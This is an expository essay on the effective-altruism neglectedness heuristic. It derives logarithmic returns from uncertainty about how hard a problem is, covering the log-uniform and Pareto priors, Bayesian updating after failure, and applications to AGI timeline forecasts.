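# Deriving the neglectedness heuristic from uncertainty about how hard a problem is

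## The neglectedness heuristic and the question it leaves open

The neglectedness heuristic is the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, it is better to work on the problem that has received less money and labour. It is used mainly in effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and charity workers who try to do as much good as they can with their resources. The usual reason for it is diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem take the easiest opportunities, so later dollars and hours tend to achieve less.

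Suppose a donor has to choose between two diseases whose cures would do equal good. Researchers have spent $10 million looking for the first cure and $10 billion looking for the second, and they have found neither. How much more does the donor's next dollar do for the first disease? A difference of 20% would be too small to matter beside everything else the donor doesn't know, but the common answer in effective altruism is much larger. According to *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, part of a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on work with social impact, if two problems are similar in scale and one gets ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder. By that rule, the next dollar does about a thousand times as much for the first disease.

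Similar gaps exist between real causes. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts philanthropic spending at about $400 million a year against factory farming and $6–10 billion on climate change, 15 to 25 times as much. For a donor who trusts the rule, climate change would have to be 15 to 25 times larger, or easier, to rank equally with factory farming. The donor's choice therefore depends a good deal on whether the rule is right about the size of the effect, and we can't determine that from diminishing returns alone.

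### Three factors and how they cancel

The rule belongs to a wider method for comparing problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

- Scale is the good that people would do by solving the whole problem.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that they could expect to solve by doubling the effort on it.
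- Neglectedness is the inverse of the effort already there. One extra dollar is a ten-millionth of the effort on the first disease and a ten-billionth of the effort on the second.

Written as ratios, the three multiply like this:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra dollar)

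"Share of problem solved" and "proportional increase in effort" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar on both sides. The equation therefore holds for every problem, whether returns diminish, stay level or increase. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher who worked on how to set priorities, presented the factorisation in his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold* and called it "mathematically trivial". He defended it by saying that the three factors are easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

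William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder split the equation differently in a passage quoted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They define tractability as the overall easiness of the problem, meaning the whole solution divided by all the work it would take. Their remaining factor, "leverage", is how much easier progress is at the current margin than on average. This version has no term for past effort. Whether neglectedness appears in the equation depends on how the factors are defined, so its presence is not evidence that neglected problems are better.

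The arithmetic depends on how solvability is defined and on the period over which effort is counted. 80,000 Hours defines solvability once as a share of "the problem" and once as a share of "the remaining problem". If people have already solved half of a problem, 10% of the whole is 20% of what remains, so anyone multiplying the factors has to measure scale on the same base as solvability. 80,000 Hours scores annual spending, but notes in its guide that for a one-off solution such as a malaria vaccine, the relevant figure is everything spent over the history of the research. If spending has grown at a small, steady rate *f*, this cumulative effort *z* is about *R*/*f*, where *R* is the yearly effort, so the ratio of effort between two problems with the same growth rate is the same by either measure.

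80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, then adds the scores. A problem with $10 million a year of direct spending gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one with $10 billion gets 2. This six-point difference represents the same thousandfold gap as before. The totals suggest that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but 80,000 Hours says it doesn't believe the differences are really that large.

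### Marginal and average returns

Everything above concerns the marginal return, the expected benefit of one more unit of effort. The average return, total benefit divided by total effort, can be very different. For example, 80,000 Hours cites estimates that a donor who paid to vaccinate more children in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s could have saved lives at roughly $300 each, in 2025 dollars. Large funders such as Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, have since funded most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now open to donors cost around $3,000 per life. Someone who used the average of past spending to estimate what the next dollar would achieve would include the $300 lives and overestimate it.

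Cotton-Barratt points out in *The law of logarithmic returns* that the average value of research would be the right guide only if work that nobody did now could never be done later. Usually somebody does it later, so an extra dollar buys an earlier answer.

The distinction also explains why the world may do well to spend far more on the second disease than on the first, if there is more in total to do there, even though a single donor does more good by giving to the first. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the second disease then has higher absolute priority and the first has higher marginal priority. The heuristic is about marginal priority, but it is easy to misread as a claim that crowded problems don't matter.

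### The missing assumption

The equation allows a difference in tractability to cancel a difference in neglectedness. In the example of the two diseases, the first is a thousand times more neglected. If doubling the effort on it would solve 0.01% of the problem, while doubling the effort on the second would solve 10%, then the second is a thousand times more tractable, and the donor's next dollar does the same good on either disease.

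What the heuristic needs, then, is a reason to expect that tractability doesn't rise as a problem becomes more crowded. How fast it rises depends on the shape of the returns. Suppose for the moment that both diseases follow the same curve, with the first at $10 million and the second at $10 billion. Some simple curves give these results:

| How total benefit grows with effort | Tractability of the second disease relative to the first | Good done by the next dollar on the first disease relative to the second |
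|---|---|---|
| In proportion to effort | 1,000 times as high | The same |
| As the square root of effort | About 32 times as high | About 32 times as much |
| As the logarithm of effort | The same | 1,000 times as much |
| Towards a ceiling, with the shortfall proportional to 1/effort | A thousandth as high | 1,000,000 times as much |

The first row describes repetitive work at constant cost, where past effort makes no difference. The other three rows describe diminishing returns. In all three, the neglected disease is the better choice, but how much better varies by a factor of about 30,000. Anybody who argues from "returns diminish" to "a thousand times as much" is assuming the third row without saying so.

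That row is logarithmic returns: each doubling of cumulative effort brings the same expected benefit. Going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $10 billion to $20 billion, at a thousandth of the cost. The equivalence with constant tractability takes two steps. Let *s* be the share of the problem solved, and let a small proportional increase in effort, d*z*/*z*, always solve the same multiple *k* of itself:

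d*s* = *k* × d*z*/*z*

Adding up these small gains gives

*s* = *k* ln *z* + a constant

where ln is the natural logarithm. Running the steps backwards, logarithmic returns imply a tractability that stays put and a marginal return of *k*/*z*, which falls in inverse proportion to the effort already spent. The Forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* sets out the same division of labour. Its bare version of the framework is "assumption-free", and logarithmic returns come in only with the further assumption that scale and tractability don't change with total spending.

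Strictly, the definition by doubling measures the average return over the next doubling, not the marginal return. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does about 1.44 times as much as the average dollar in that doubling. This factor is the same for every problem with logarithmic returns, so it cancels when a donor compares two of them.

A harder difficulty is that two real diseases may have different values of *k*, even if both have logarithmic returns. The thousandfold answer requires that the crowded disease not have the higher *k*, but it might well have. The Forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that funders who share a donor's values will already have gone to the more promising causes, which weakens the link between low funding and high marginal impact. The heuristic thus relies on claims about both how returns fall within a problem and how problems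 compare.

80,000 Hours is fairly open about the first of these. It says in its framework that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". In a note to the guide, it calls the logarithmic shape the most plausible and most widely used, but allows that returns might diminish even faster or slightly slower. It also cites work by Cotton-Barratt for theoretical arguments in favor of the logarithm.

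### Where the argument came from

Cotton-Barratt was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed. He presented a first version of his models at a conference there in July 2014 and developed them in a series of posts over the following months. The opening post, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, starts with problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), producing a machine superintelligence, and writing down a concrete description of human values. People often don't know how hard such problems are, even to within a factor of ten. Giving a laptop to every child is also hard, but a planner could estimate the cost fairly well. Ordinary benefit-cost analysis needs such an estimate, and for fusion or Goldbach there isn't one.

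People still have to decide how much to spend on these problems, so they act on some belief about difficulty, even if they never state it. Cotton-Barratt stated this belief as a prior, meaning the probabilities a person would assign to the possible difficulties before anyone starts work. If those probabilities are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude of difficulty, the chance that the next dollar solves the problem is roughly inversely proportional to the dollars already spent.

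He put a value on that chance in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), published that December. For a single funder, the benefit of an extra dollar now comes to *kB*/*z*, where *B* is the benefit of having the solution this year rather than next, *z* is the effort so far, and *k* is a constant that reflects how likely a solution is and how long it may take. He noticed that *B*, *z* and *k* correspond to scale, neglectedness and tractability, which the charity evaluator GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were already using informally to choose causes. "We did not set out to reproduce the three-factor model", he wrote, and he took the agreement as some evidence that the model was robust.

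The close fit between Cotton-Barratt's formula and today's definitions is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any marginal return can be written as a scale times a tractability times 1/*z*. The fit is also less of a coincidence because he had a hand in both. EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry (importance, tractability and neglectedness) traces the informal version to Holden Karnofsky's work for GiveWell around 2013, and credits the formal definitions in 80,000 Hours' version to Cotton-Barratt, in late 2014. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* records that 80,000 Hours had earlier scored solvability qualitatively, before it moved to the share of a problem solved by doubling the resources.

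The more interesting result is that *k* hardly changes in his model as effort accumulates. This result, which the bare framework can't supply, is a reason to pick the logarithmic row of the table even if we haven't seen returns diminish in the field concerned. It follows from our ignorance of how hard the problem is, and it would apply even to a problem on which nobody has yet made visible progress.

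By February 2015 Cotton-Barratt had gathered the series into an overview, where he called the models "quite crude but easy to work with". He meant them to make rough estimates easier and to give others something to build on. He limited them to problems that somebody might solve once and for all, such as finding a malaria vaccine. Handing out insecticide-treated bednets is different because it scales up something whose cost-effectiveness is roughly known. Returns there may diminish too, since a sensible charity sends its first nets where malaria is worst, but the rate depends on where the disease is and has little to do with uncertainty about difficulty.

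## From unknown difficulty to returns that fall with effort

Cotton-Barratt begins with a drastically simplified model in which each problem has a difficulty, *D*, the total effort needed to solve it. Effort achieves nothing until the cumulative total reaches *D*, which solves the whole problem. If *D* for an economical fusion reactor is $300 billion, the first $299 billion buys no usable power.

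In hindsight, a graph of benefit against effort for such a problem would show a flat line with a single step, not diminishing returns. The smooth curve shows the expected benefit before anyone knows where the step is. Returns people expect before they know the difficulty are usually called *ex ante* returns, and those they eventually get are called *ex post* returns. For a single problem, the argument concerns only ex ante returns, so the history of one problem can do little to confirm or refute it.

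### Equal chances for every doubling

Suppose a donor believes that *D* lies somewhere between a lower bound *x* and an upper bound *y*, and gives the same probability to every doubling in between. This is a log-uniform prior. Cotton-Barratt draws it as a box, because on a logarithmic scale the probability forms a rectangle. The rectangle is ln(*y*/*x*) wide and its area has to be 1, so its height is 1/ln(*y*/*x*). The chance that *D* lies below some level of effort *z* is the part of the rectangle to the left of *z*:

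chance of success by *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Let *x* be $1 million and *y* be $1 trillion. This range spans six tenfold steps, or about twenty doublings, so each tenfold step has a one-in-six chance of containing the solution and each doubling has a chance of about 5%. At the outset, the donor should expect a one-in-three chance of success by $100 million and a two-in-three chance by $10 billion.

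The marginal chance, which is what one more dollar adds, is the slope of this curve. The slope of ln *z* is 1/*z*, so

marginal chance of success at *z* = 1 / (*z* ln(*y*/*x*))

The logarithm is fixed for any one problem (about 13.8 in the example), so the marginal chance of success is inversely proportional to the effort already spent. It falls 100-fold as spending rises from $100 million to $10 billion. The expected benefit is the chance of success times the good that a solution would do, so it grows logarithmically with effort.

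### Why beliefs might be roughly flat

Cotton-Barratt doesn't claim that anyone's real beliefs look like a rectangle. He suggests that someone who knew nothing about the size of a problem should instead use a power law, which leads to the Pareto distribution. But most people have a little scattered evidence that they couldn't turn into an exact curve, so he asks what shape their beliefs are likely to have.

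He limits the question to problems whose difficulty people are very unsure about. His test is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability, though he allows a stricter or looser figure. The example passes easily, with about 17% in each tenfold range. A box passes only if *y* is at least 2,150 times *x*.

If beliefs pass the test, he argues, the curve on a logarithmic scale can't be very narrow. It is likely to be smooth, because so much uncertainty blurs sharp features, and it will probably have a single hump unless people have distinct ideas about how to solve the problem. A broad, smooth curve is never too far from level over a short stretch, which is what he means by "locally flat". In his illustrative curve, the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. He calls the fit neither fantastic nor terrible, and he likes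 the box partly because it is quick to use.

A factor of two in the height of the prior has a fairly small effect when the levels of effort are far apart. For any smooth prior, the marginal chance of success is the height of the curve at *z*, on the logarithmic scale, divided by *z*. If the curve is equally high at $100 million and $10 billion, the marginal chance falls 100-fold between them. If it is half as high at $10 billion, the fall is 200-fold, and if it is twice as high, the fall is 50-fold. Most of the fall in each case comes from dividing by *z*, which is needed because effort is measured in dollars while uncertainty about difficulty is expressed in multiples. This is probably the most robust part of the derivation, at least for comparing two levels of effort on one problem. Comparisons between problems are less secure because their curves may be centred in very different places.

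The curve can't be flat everywhere, because the area under it would then be infinite, and probabilities have to add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt describes two situations in which an edge of the flat region causes problems.

Some tasks combine a part of unknown difficulty with a repetitive part that takes a known amount of effort, say 1,000 units. Developing a drug might be like this, if discovering it could cost almost anything but the clinical trials have a known minimum cost. Nobody can finish such a task with less than 1,000 units, and much of the probability of finishing may lie just above that. Suppose the effort needed for the unknown part is log-uniform between 1 unit and 1 million. Half the time it takes less than 1,000, so doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 has a 50% chance of success. The next doubling has an 8% chance and the one after that 6%, with later doublings approaching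 the usual 5%. Returns are roughly logarithmic only well above 1,000. Below 1,000, the next unit has no chance of finishing the task, so on this measure a problem that has already received 200 units is less promising than one that has received 1,100.

The opposite happens when people already know a slow method that is sure to work, but takes perhaps 100,000 units of effort, and wonder whether a quicker one exists. Returns may be logarithmic while they search for the shortcut. But all the probability that there is no shortcut is concentrated at 100,000 units, so a team that has put 99,000 units into the slow method should carry on.

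### What changes when people have already failed

The probabilities so far are those a donor would assign before anyone started work. A donor looking at the problem today also knows that people have spent *z* without solving it, so its difficulty must be more than *z*.

To take account of this, the donor cuts off the part of the box to the left of *z* and scales up the rest until its area is 1 again. The new box runs from *z* to *y*. The chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem, given that it is still unsolved, is the hazard rate:

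hazard rate at *z* = 1 / (*z* ln(*y*/*z*))

The lower bound *x* has dropped out because, once effort has passed it, how easy the problem might have been no longer matters. The table shows the example from $100 million almost to the upper bound.

| Effort spent so far | Chance of success by this point, judged at the outset | Chance from the next $1 million, judged at the outset | Chance from the next $1 million, given failure so far | Median difficulty, given failure so far |
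|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 33% | 724 in a million | 1,086 in a million | $10 billion |
| $1 billion | 50% | 72 in a million | 145 in a million | $32 billion |
| $10 billion | 67% | 7 in a million | 22 in a million | $100 billion |
| $100 billion | 83% | 0.7 in a million | 4.3 in a million | $316 billion |
| $368 billion | 93% | 0.2 in a million | 2.7 in a million | $607 billion |
| $900 billion | 99% | 0.08 in a million | 10.5 in a million | $949 billion |

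As effort grows 100-fold, from $100 million to $10 billion, the marginal chance of success judged at the outset falls 100-fold, but the hazard rate falls only 50-fold. This is because failure over that span rules out half of the logarithmic range that remained at $100 million, which makes the remaining probability twice as dense.

A donor choosing between unsolved problems should use the hazard rate, because it accounts for the fact that they are still unsolved. For the two diseases at the start, with $10 million and $10 billion already spent on them, the same bounds of $1 million and $1 trillion make the next dollar about 400 times as likely to cure the neglected disease. The simple rule gives 1,000 times. The ratio also depends on the upper bound, *y*. If the donor thought that neither cure could cost more than $20 billion, the ratio would fall to about 90.

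In terms of the three factors, tractability rises as people fail to solve the problem. The chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds is about 7.5% at $100 million, 15% at $10 billion and 30% at $100 billion. Once updated on failure, the box model gives a reason for tractability to rise slowly, over most of the range, compared with the fall in neglectedness. This doesn't quite justify the heuristic's assumption that tractability doesn't rise as a problem becomes more crowded.

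### Where the heuristic reverses

Near the upper bound, the hazard rate rises with spending. It is lowest where *z* ln(*y*/*z*) is highest. The slope of that expression is ln(*y*/*z*) − 1, which reaches zero when *z* = *y*/*e*, or about 37% of the upper bound. Past that point, each further dollar has a better chance of solving the problem than the one before. In the example, this happens after $368 billion. By $900 billion, the next dollar is about as likely to solve the problem as it was at $26 billion, and someone following the hazard rate would prefer the problem with $900 billion already spent on it to the same problem with $100 billion.

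The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the donor being certain about the upper bound *y*. At $900 billion, the donor must be sure that the problem will be solved before effort grows by another 11%, which is odd after so much effort has failed. It would be more natural to decide that $1 trillion was too low. Few problems would get this far anyway, because the donor initially gave only a 7% chance that the problem would still be unsolved at $368 billion. The reversal makes more sense when the upper bound is real, as with a slow method that is sure to work.

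### What a long failure teaches

With a log-uniform prior, the median difficulty after spending *z* without success is √(*zy*), the midpoint between *z* and *y* on a logarithmic scale. In the example, the median starts at $1 billion, rises to $10 billion after $100 million of failed effort, and reaches $100 billion after $10 billion. The median remaining effort also grows, from about $1 billion at the start to $90 billion after the first $10 billion, and continues to grow until people have spent a quarter of *y*.

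As people work on the problem without solving it, the solution gets further away in dollars but closer as a multiple of past spending. After $100 million, the median difficulty is 100 times what people have spent, or $10 billion. After $10 billion, it is only 10 times, or $100 billion. A research group that reports only one of these measures could make the same record look hopeless or encouraging.

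All of this takes for granted that a solution exists. Some problems have none, and a long failure is evidence that this may be one of them. Let *s* be the chance, before work starts, that the problem is soluble, and let *q* be the share of the logarithmic range that effort has covered. By Bayes' rule,

chance that the problem is soluble, after failure = *s*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *sq*)

If the donor began at 80%, the chance falls to 67% once effort has covered half the range, which takes $1 billion in the example. It falls to 57% at $10 billion and 40% at $100 billion.

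The same calculation appears in a puzzle in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994). Someone is looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. The easiest way to work out the odds is to add two locked drawers for the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere, which makes ten equally likely places. After finding four drawers empty, the searcher can open four of the six remaining places, and so should lower the chance of finding the letter from 80% to 67%. But the searcher should also raise the chance that it is in the next drawer, from one in ten to one in six.

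Research problems have the same structure, except that each drawer costs more to open than the last. If we divide the range from $1 million to $1 trillion into eight drawers of equal probability, each drawer ends at 5.6 times the spending at which it starts. Opening the first takes another $4.6 million, and opening the fifth takes $4.6 billion. By the time we reach it, the fifth has a one in six chance of containing the solution, compared with one in ten for the first, but it costs a thousand times as much, so the chance per dollar is 600 times lower. The chance that the next doubling of spending solves the problem can therefore rise even as the chance per additional dollar falls.

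Allowing for insolubility also strengthens the heuristic a little. The hazard rate becomes

*s* / (*z* [ln(*y*/*x*) − *s* ln(*z*/*x*)])

With *s* at 80%, the hazard rate falls 64-fold between $100 million and $10 billion, compared with 50-fold when the donor is sure a solution exists. The reversal near the upper bound also disappears. In the example, an initial chance of about 7% that there is no solution is enough to keep the hazard rate falling all the way to $1 trillion. After a very long failure, the possibility that there is nothing to find becomes more likely relative to the possibility that a solution is close.

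Falk and her colleagues borrow a Sherlock Holmes story that shows how much depends on that initial doubt. Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so for him the chance that the next bust holds it rises with each empty one he smashes, until the last is certain to hold it. If he had started with an even chance that his theory was wrong, then after five empty busts the sixth would have had only a one-in-seven chance of holding the pearl.

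People find this kind of updating hard. Falk and colleagues gave versions of the desk problem, and of a matching problem about waiting for a bus, to 61 university and high-school students. Only 12 saw that one chance falls while the other rises, and none got the numbers right. About two-thirds of the answers held one of the chances constant. Some students insisted that the letter still had an 80% chance of being in the desk, which makes the next drawer look too promising. Others kept the next drawer at 10%, which makes it look worse than it is. When the researchers drew the two locked drawers in a picture, 18 of 54 new students solved the desk problem, but none then solved the bus problem. These results are weak evidence of how badly research funders would do, since funders have years of reports to read, but they are still a reason to write the calculation out.

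Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who faces a continuous range of projects, of which at most one can succeed and whose costs rise without limit. Each failed project makes it less likely that the innovation is feasible, by the same formula as above, but more likely that any particular untried project is the right one. They prove that if such a search is worth starting, the researcher should never abandon it before success, although the amount of searching shrinks towards zero. If the researcher did plan to stop, the last project tried would be only just worth its cost. Its failure would raise the chances of the untried projects next to it, which cost barely more, so stopping there would be a mistake.

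The reverse happens in the "bandit" models that economists often use for innovation. There the researcher has a single project that is either good or bad, and each failure makes it look worse until it is time to quit. The effect of a failure depends on whether it rules out one approach among many or counts against the only one. Benkert and Letina's example involves both effects. Once scientists knew that a parasite causes malaria, they had to find out how it spreads. Failing to find the parasite in soil made water a more likely source, if their methods could detect it, but also suggested that the methods might not work.

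The box model resembles the case with many approaches, because each stretch of effort that fails shifts probability to the stretches that remain. The result that the search never ends doesn't carry over exactly, because a funder could exhaust a range that stops at $1 trillion. But Benkert and Letina's warning against ending a search by a preset "alarm clock" applies to both. After a long run of failure, a funder has reason to slow spending well before there is reason to stop.

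How far to revise a forecast after failure also depends on how firmly it was held. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applied a related method to artificial general intelligence (programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human), using the fact that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. In two of his three versions, a "trial" is a percentage increase in research labour or computing power. He preferred this to a fixed amount because he didn't know the order of magnitude of effort required. He also gave an initial probability of 10–20% to the possibility that nobody could ever build it. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, illustrates the method with a forecast that starts at a 1 in 100 chance of success per trial. After 100 failures, a loosely held forecast falls to 1 in 200, but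 a firmly held one falls only to 1 in 110. Davidson concluded that the failure up to 2020 was weak evidence against success by 2036. Somebody who gave success by 2036 a very low chance would mostly be relying on what they had believed before the research began.

### What the derivation assumes

The model is for one-off problems, so it leaves out work like handing out bednets. Cotton-Barratt mainly has research questions in mind, though he thinks some political campaigns for systemic change might also qualify. Research questions can often be broken into smaller ones, but he points out that people may learn little from solving a few of them, because nearly all the difficulty can lie in a single sub-question.

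The threshold assumption matters here too. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) instead models effort as shifting the odds of a good outcome by a fixed proportion. In that model, uncertainty about the underlying chance of success lowers the expected effect of extra effort.

People also have to be able to recognise a solution, because they can cut off the box below *z* only if they would have noticed success before then. This is fairly safe to assume for the Goldbach conjecture, since mathematicians can check a proof. But somebody might write down the right concrete description of human values, which is also on Cotton-Barratt's list, without anyone being able to tell. If people couldn't recognise success at all, they would learn nothing from not seeing a solution. The marginal chance at each level of effort would then stay as estimated at the outset, which in the example means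 it falls 100-fold as effort grows.

The formulas treat all units of effort as interchangeable. Cotton-Barratt admits that resources differ and that people may get lucky or unlucky. He believed that allowing for this wouldn't change expectations by much, but he left a closer examination for later. These differences could change *z* a lot. If ten teams try the same idea without knowing about each other, they haven't explored ten times as much as one team. A unit of old work may also count for less than a unit of new work, if today's researchers have instruments that their predecessors lacked. Epoch AI explains that if Davidson had counted attempts to automate work since ancient times, and treated every year alike, his method would have given a Roman engineer the same yearly chance of building artificial general intelligence as a modern laboratory. He avoided this by giving early years less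 weight, in line with population or economic growth. A donor who applies the heuristic to an old problem needs a similar adjustment, so the problem's neglectedness depends partly on a judgement about which past work was relevant.

Finally, the donor must have no inside evidence about how near the solution is. The hazard rate is positive at every moment, so it implies some chance that the next dollar will solve the problem. This is plainly wrong for fusion. Cotton-Barratt notes that an extra $100 today has practically no chance of producing an economical reactor today, because anyone can see that the reactor isn't that close. Davidson admits that his own method similarly gives chances he considers too high for the years just ahead. Epoch AI adds that the method makes no sense when people know what fraction of the work they have done.

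Such evidence lowers the curve just above *z* and moves the probability further to the right. Cotton-Barratt argues that this matters less than it seems to, because a donor's $100 doesn't have to be the last $100 needed to reach *D*. It adds to the total, so it can bring forward the day cumulative effort reaches *D*, even if that day is decades away. The relevant probability is then spread over all the effort people will put in later, and lowering the curve just above *z* removes only a small part of it.

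## What other beliefs about difficulty imply

The box is only one way to describe uncertainty about difficulty. A donor might think middling difficulties are more likely than extreme ones, refuse to name an upper bound, or doubt that the problem has a fixed difficulty. Each of these beliefs has its own hazard rate, which is the probability density at *z* divided by the chance that the difficulty is greater than *z*.

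The heuristic holds exactly among unsolved problems only if the hazard rate falls in inverse proportion to *z*. The table compares six beliefs against this condition. They all have a median difficulty of $1 billion, like the box from $1 million to $1 trillion, so they differ only in shape. Both columns of numbers cover a 100-fold increase in effort, for which the simple rule implies a 100-fold fall.

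| Belief about difficulty | Hazard rate after *z* without success | Fall from $10 million to $1 billion | Fall from $1 billion to $100 billion | What it implies for crowded problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 1 / (*z* ln(*y*/*z*)) | 60-fold | 33-fold | Much worse, until effort nears the upper bound |
| Pareto | *α*/*z* | 100-fold | 100-fold | Worse in exact proportion to past effort |
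| Exponential | *λ* | None | None | No worse than neglected ones |
| Lognormal, with a spread of one order of magnitude | φ(*u*) / (*σz*[1 − Φ(*u*)]) | 7-fold | 34-fold | A little worse below the median, much worse above it |
| Unknown constant rate | *a* / (*b* + *z*) | 2-fold | 50-fold | Hardly worse until past effort exceeds *b* |
| Unknown chance per percentage increase in effort | *a* / (*z*[*b* + ln(*z*/*x*)]) | 150-fold | 133-fold | Worse than the simple rule predicts |

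In the lognormal row, *σ* is the spread (the standard deviation of ln *D*), *u* is the number of spreads by which *z* exceeds the median, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. The distributions in the Pareto row and the last row start at $1 million.

### The prior that gives the exact rule

Cotton-Barratt considered the Pareto distribution before he turned to the box. With a Pareto prior, the chance that the difficulty exceeds *z* is (*x*/*z*)^*α*, where *x* is the lowest possible difficulty and *α* sets how fast the chance falls. The hazard rate is then *α*/*z*, so the one-over-effort law holds exactly, however much effort has already failed.

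The log-uniform prior gives that law exactly for chances judged at the outset, but only roughly for chances judged after failure. No prior can give it exactly for both, because the chance judged at the outset is the chance judged after failure times the probability that the problem is still unsolved, which shrinks as effort grows. With a Pareto prior, the next dollar's chance of success, judged at the outset, falls faster than the law predicts. When effort grows 100-fold, that chance falls 158-fold if *α* is 0.1 and 10,000-fold if *α* is 1, compared with 100-fold under the law.

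The argument for a Pareto prior assumes extreme ignorance. A hazard rate is a chance per dollar. If a donor has no idea of the scale of the problem, the only relevant sum in dollars is the *z* already spent, so the hazard rate can only be a pure number divided by *z*. *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) used this kind of argument from units to forecast when researchers would be able to tell how far they were from artificial general intelligence. It also derived the Pareto from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1 in (*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures and no successes. *New Paper*, the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, quoted the paper's practical conclusion that a Pareto prior favours strategies that pay off in the short term, compared with a less skewed distribution with the same median.

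Some people hold a Pareto belief without naming it. Lindy's law is the observation that the remaining life expectancy of things like technologies grows with their age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, shows that if expected remaining life is always proportional to age, lifetimes must follow a power law. Likewise, anyone who expects an unsolved problem to need as much more effort as people have already spent on it, whatever that amount, has a Pareto prior with *α* = 2.

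### Objections to it

One reader of Cotton-Barratt's original post asked why difficulty would follow a Pareto distribution, and whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems ever had. Cotton-Barratt replied that he wasn't really defending the distribution, and referred the reader to Fallenstein and Mennen. The question about data was reasonable, and a Pareto distribution isn't obviously the best choice. For example, *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) models runs of failures before a success with a Weibull distribution, which has a thinner tail than a Pareto.

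Cotton-Barratt had doubts about the Pareto prior. Like the box, it implies some chance of success at every moment and assumes that a solution exists. He also saw no way to derive *α* from first principles, though he thought people might estimate it from a very broad class of solved problems. He found the width of a box easier to judge by introspection.

Laplace's rule corresponds to an *α* of 1, which puts 90% of the remaining probability within the next tenfold increase in effort. This is a rather confident belief about difficulty by Cotton-Barratt's own test, which says that no tenfold range should hold more than 30%. To pass the test, *α* has to be below about 0.155. The table uses 0.1, which gives each doubling of effort a 6.7% chance of success.

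Davidson objects to what the heuristic implies about the earliest effort, where it predicts the greatest benefit. With a Pareto prior, someone who has failed for one year should give the next year the same chance of success as someone who has failed for 30 years gives the next 30. Davidson finds this unreasonable, because people know before they start that ambitious research seldom succeeds quickly. Laplace's rule would have given the first year of work on artificial general intelligence a 50% chance of success, and the first ten years 91%. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* compares this to guessing that a building will stand for about another month because it has stood for a month. We have other reasons to expect buildings to last, just as we have other reasons to expect some problems to be hard.

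The same mistake is easy to make with money. If only $1,000 has been spent on a problem and a donor applies *α*/*z* even at that level, an *α* of just 0.1 gives the next $1,000 a 6.7% chance of solving it. By that reasoning, the best investments in the world would be ambitious problems that nobody has worked on. Davidson does accept the Pareto form once people have spent much more than they first expected to need. By then, the long failure is the main reason for pessimism, and their initial beliefs hardly matter.

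### A constant chance, known or unknown

Suppose a laboratory tests compounds at random, and each has the same known chance of working, so the thousandth is as likely to work as the first. The difficulty then has an exponential distribution, with a constant hazard rate, and the laboratory has no reason to prefer a neglected problem over a crowded one with the same success rate.

The laboratory may still be very unsure how long the search will take, since the middle 90% of an exponential distribution covers a 58-fold range of effort. But that uncertainty is all about luck, and past failures don't help predict future luck. The heuristic works only if people are uncertain about something they can learn about from past failure. Davidson rejects the exponential for artificial general intelligence because, even after researchers had failed for 10,000 years, a forecaster using it would give the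 next year the same chance of success as the first.

Now suppose that the laboratory doesn't know the success rate. Each unit of effort succeeds at a constant rate *λ*, and a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, describes the laboratory's beliefs about *λ*. For any particular *λ*, the chance of no success by *z* is *e*^(−*λz*). Averaged over the gamma distribution, this becomes

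chance that the problem is still unsolved at *z* = (*b* / (*b* + *z*))^*a*

and the hazard rate is *a*/(*b* + *z*). The best estimate of the rate starts at *a*/*b* and falls with each failure. This is a Pareto distribution moved so that it begins at zero, and *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, in fact gives this version as the definition of the Pareto. The shift removes the absurd promise of the first $1,000, because the hazard rate can never be higher than *a*/*b*.

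Returns to effort diminish in this model only because each failure suggests that *λ* was low all along. The model has no fixed threshold and no easy opportunities for the first researchers to use up, so returns would stop diminishing if someone told the laboratory the true value of *λ*.

How much a record of failure should discourage a donor depends on the size of *b*. Davidson counts 64 failed years between 1956 and 2020. A forecaster who began with Laplace's one-in-two chance for the first year would, after those failures, put the chance for the next year at 1 in 66, a 33-fold fall. A forecaster who began at 1 in 300, Davidson's preferred figure, would put it at 1 in 364, a fall of 18%. The second forecaster expected a long wait, so 64 years without success is not very surprising.

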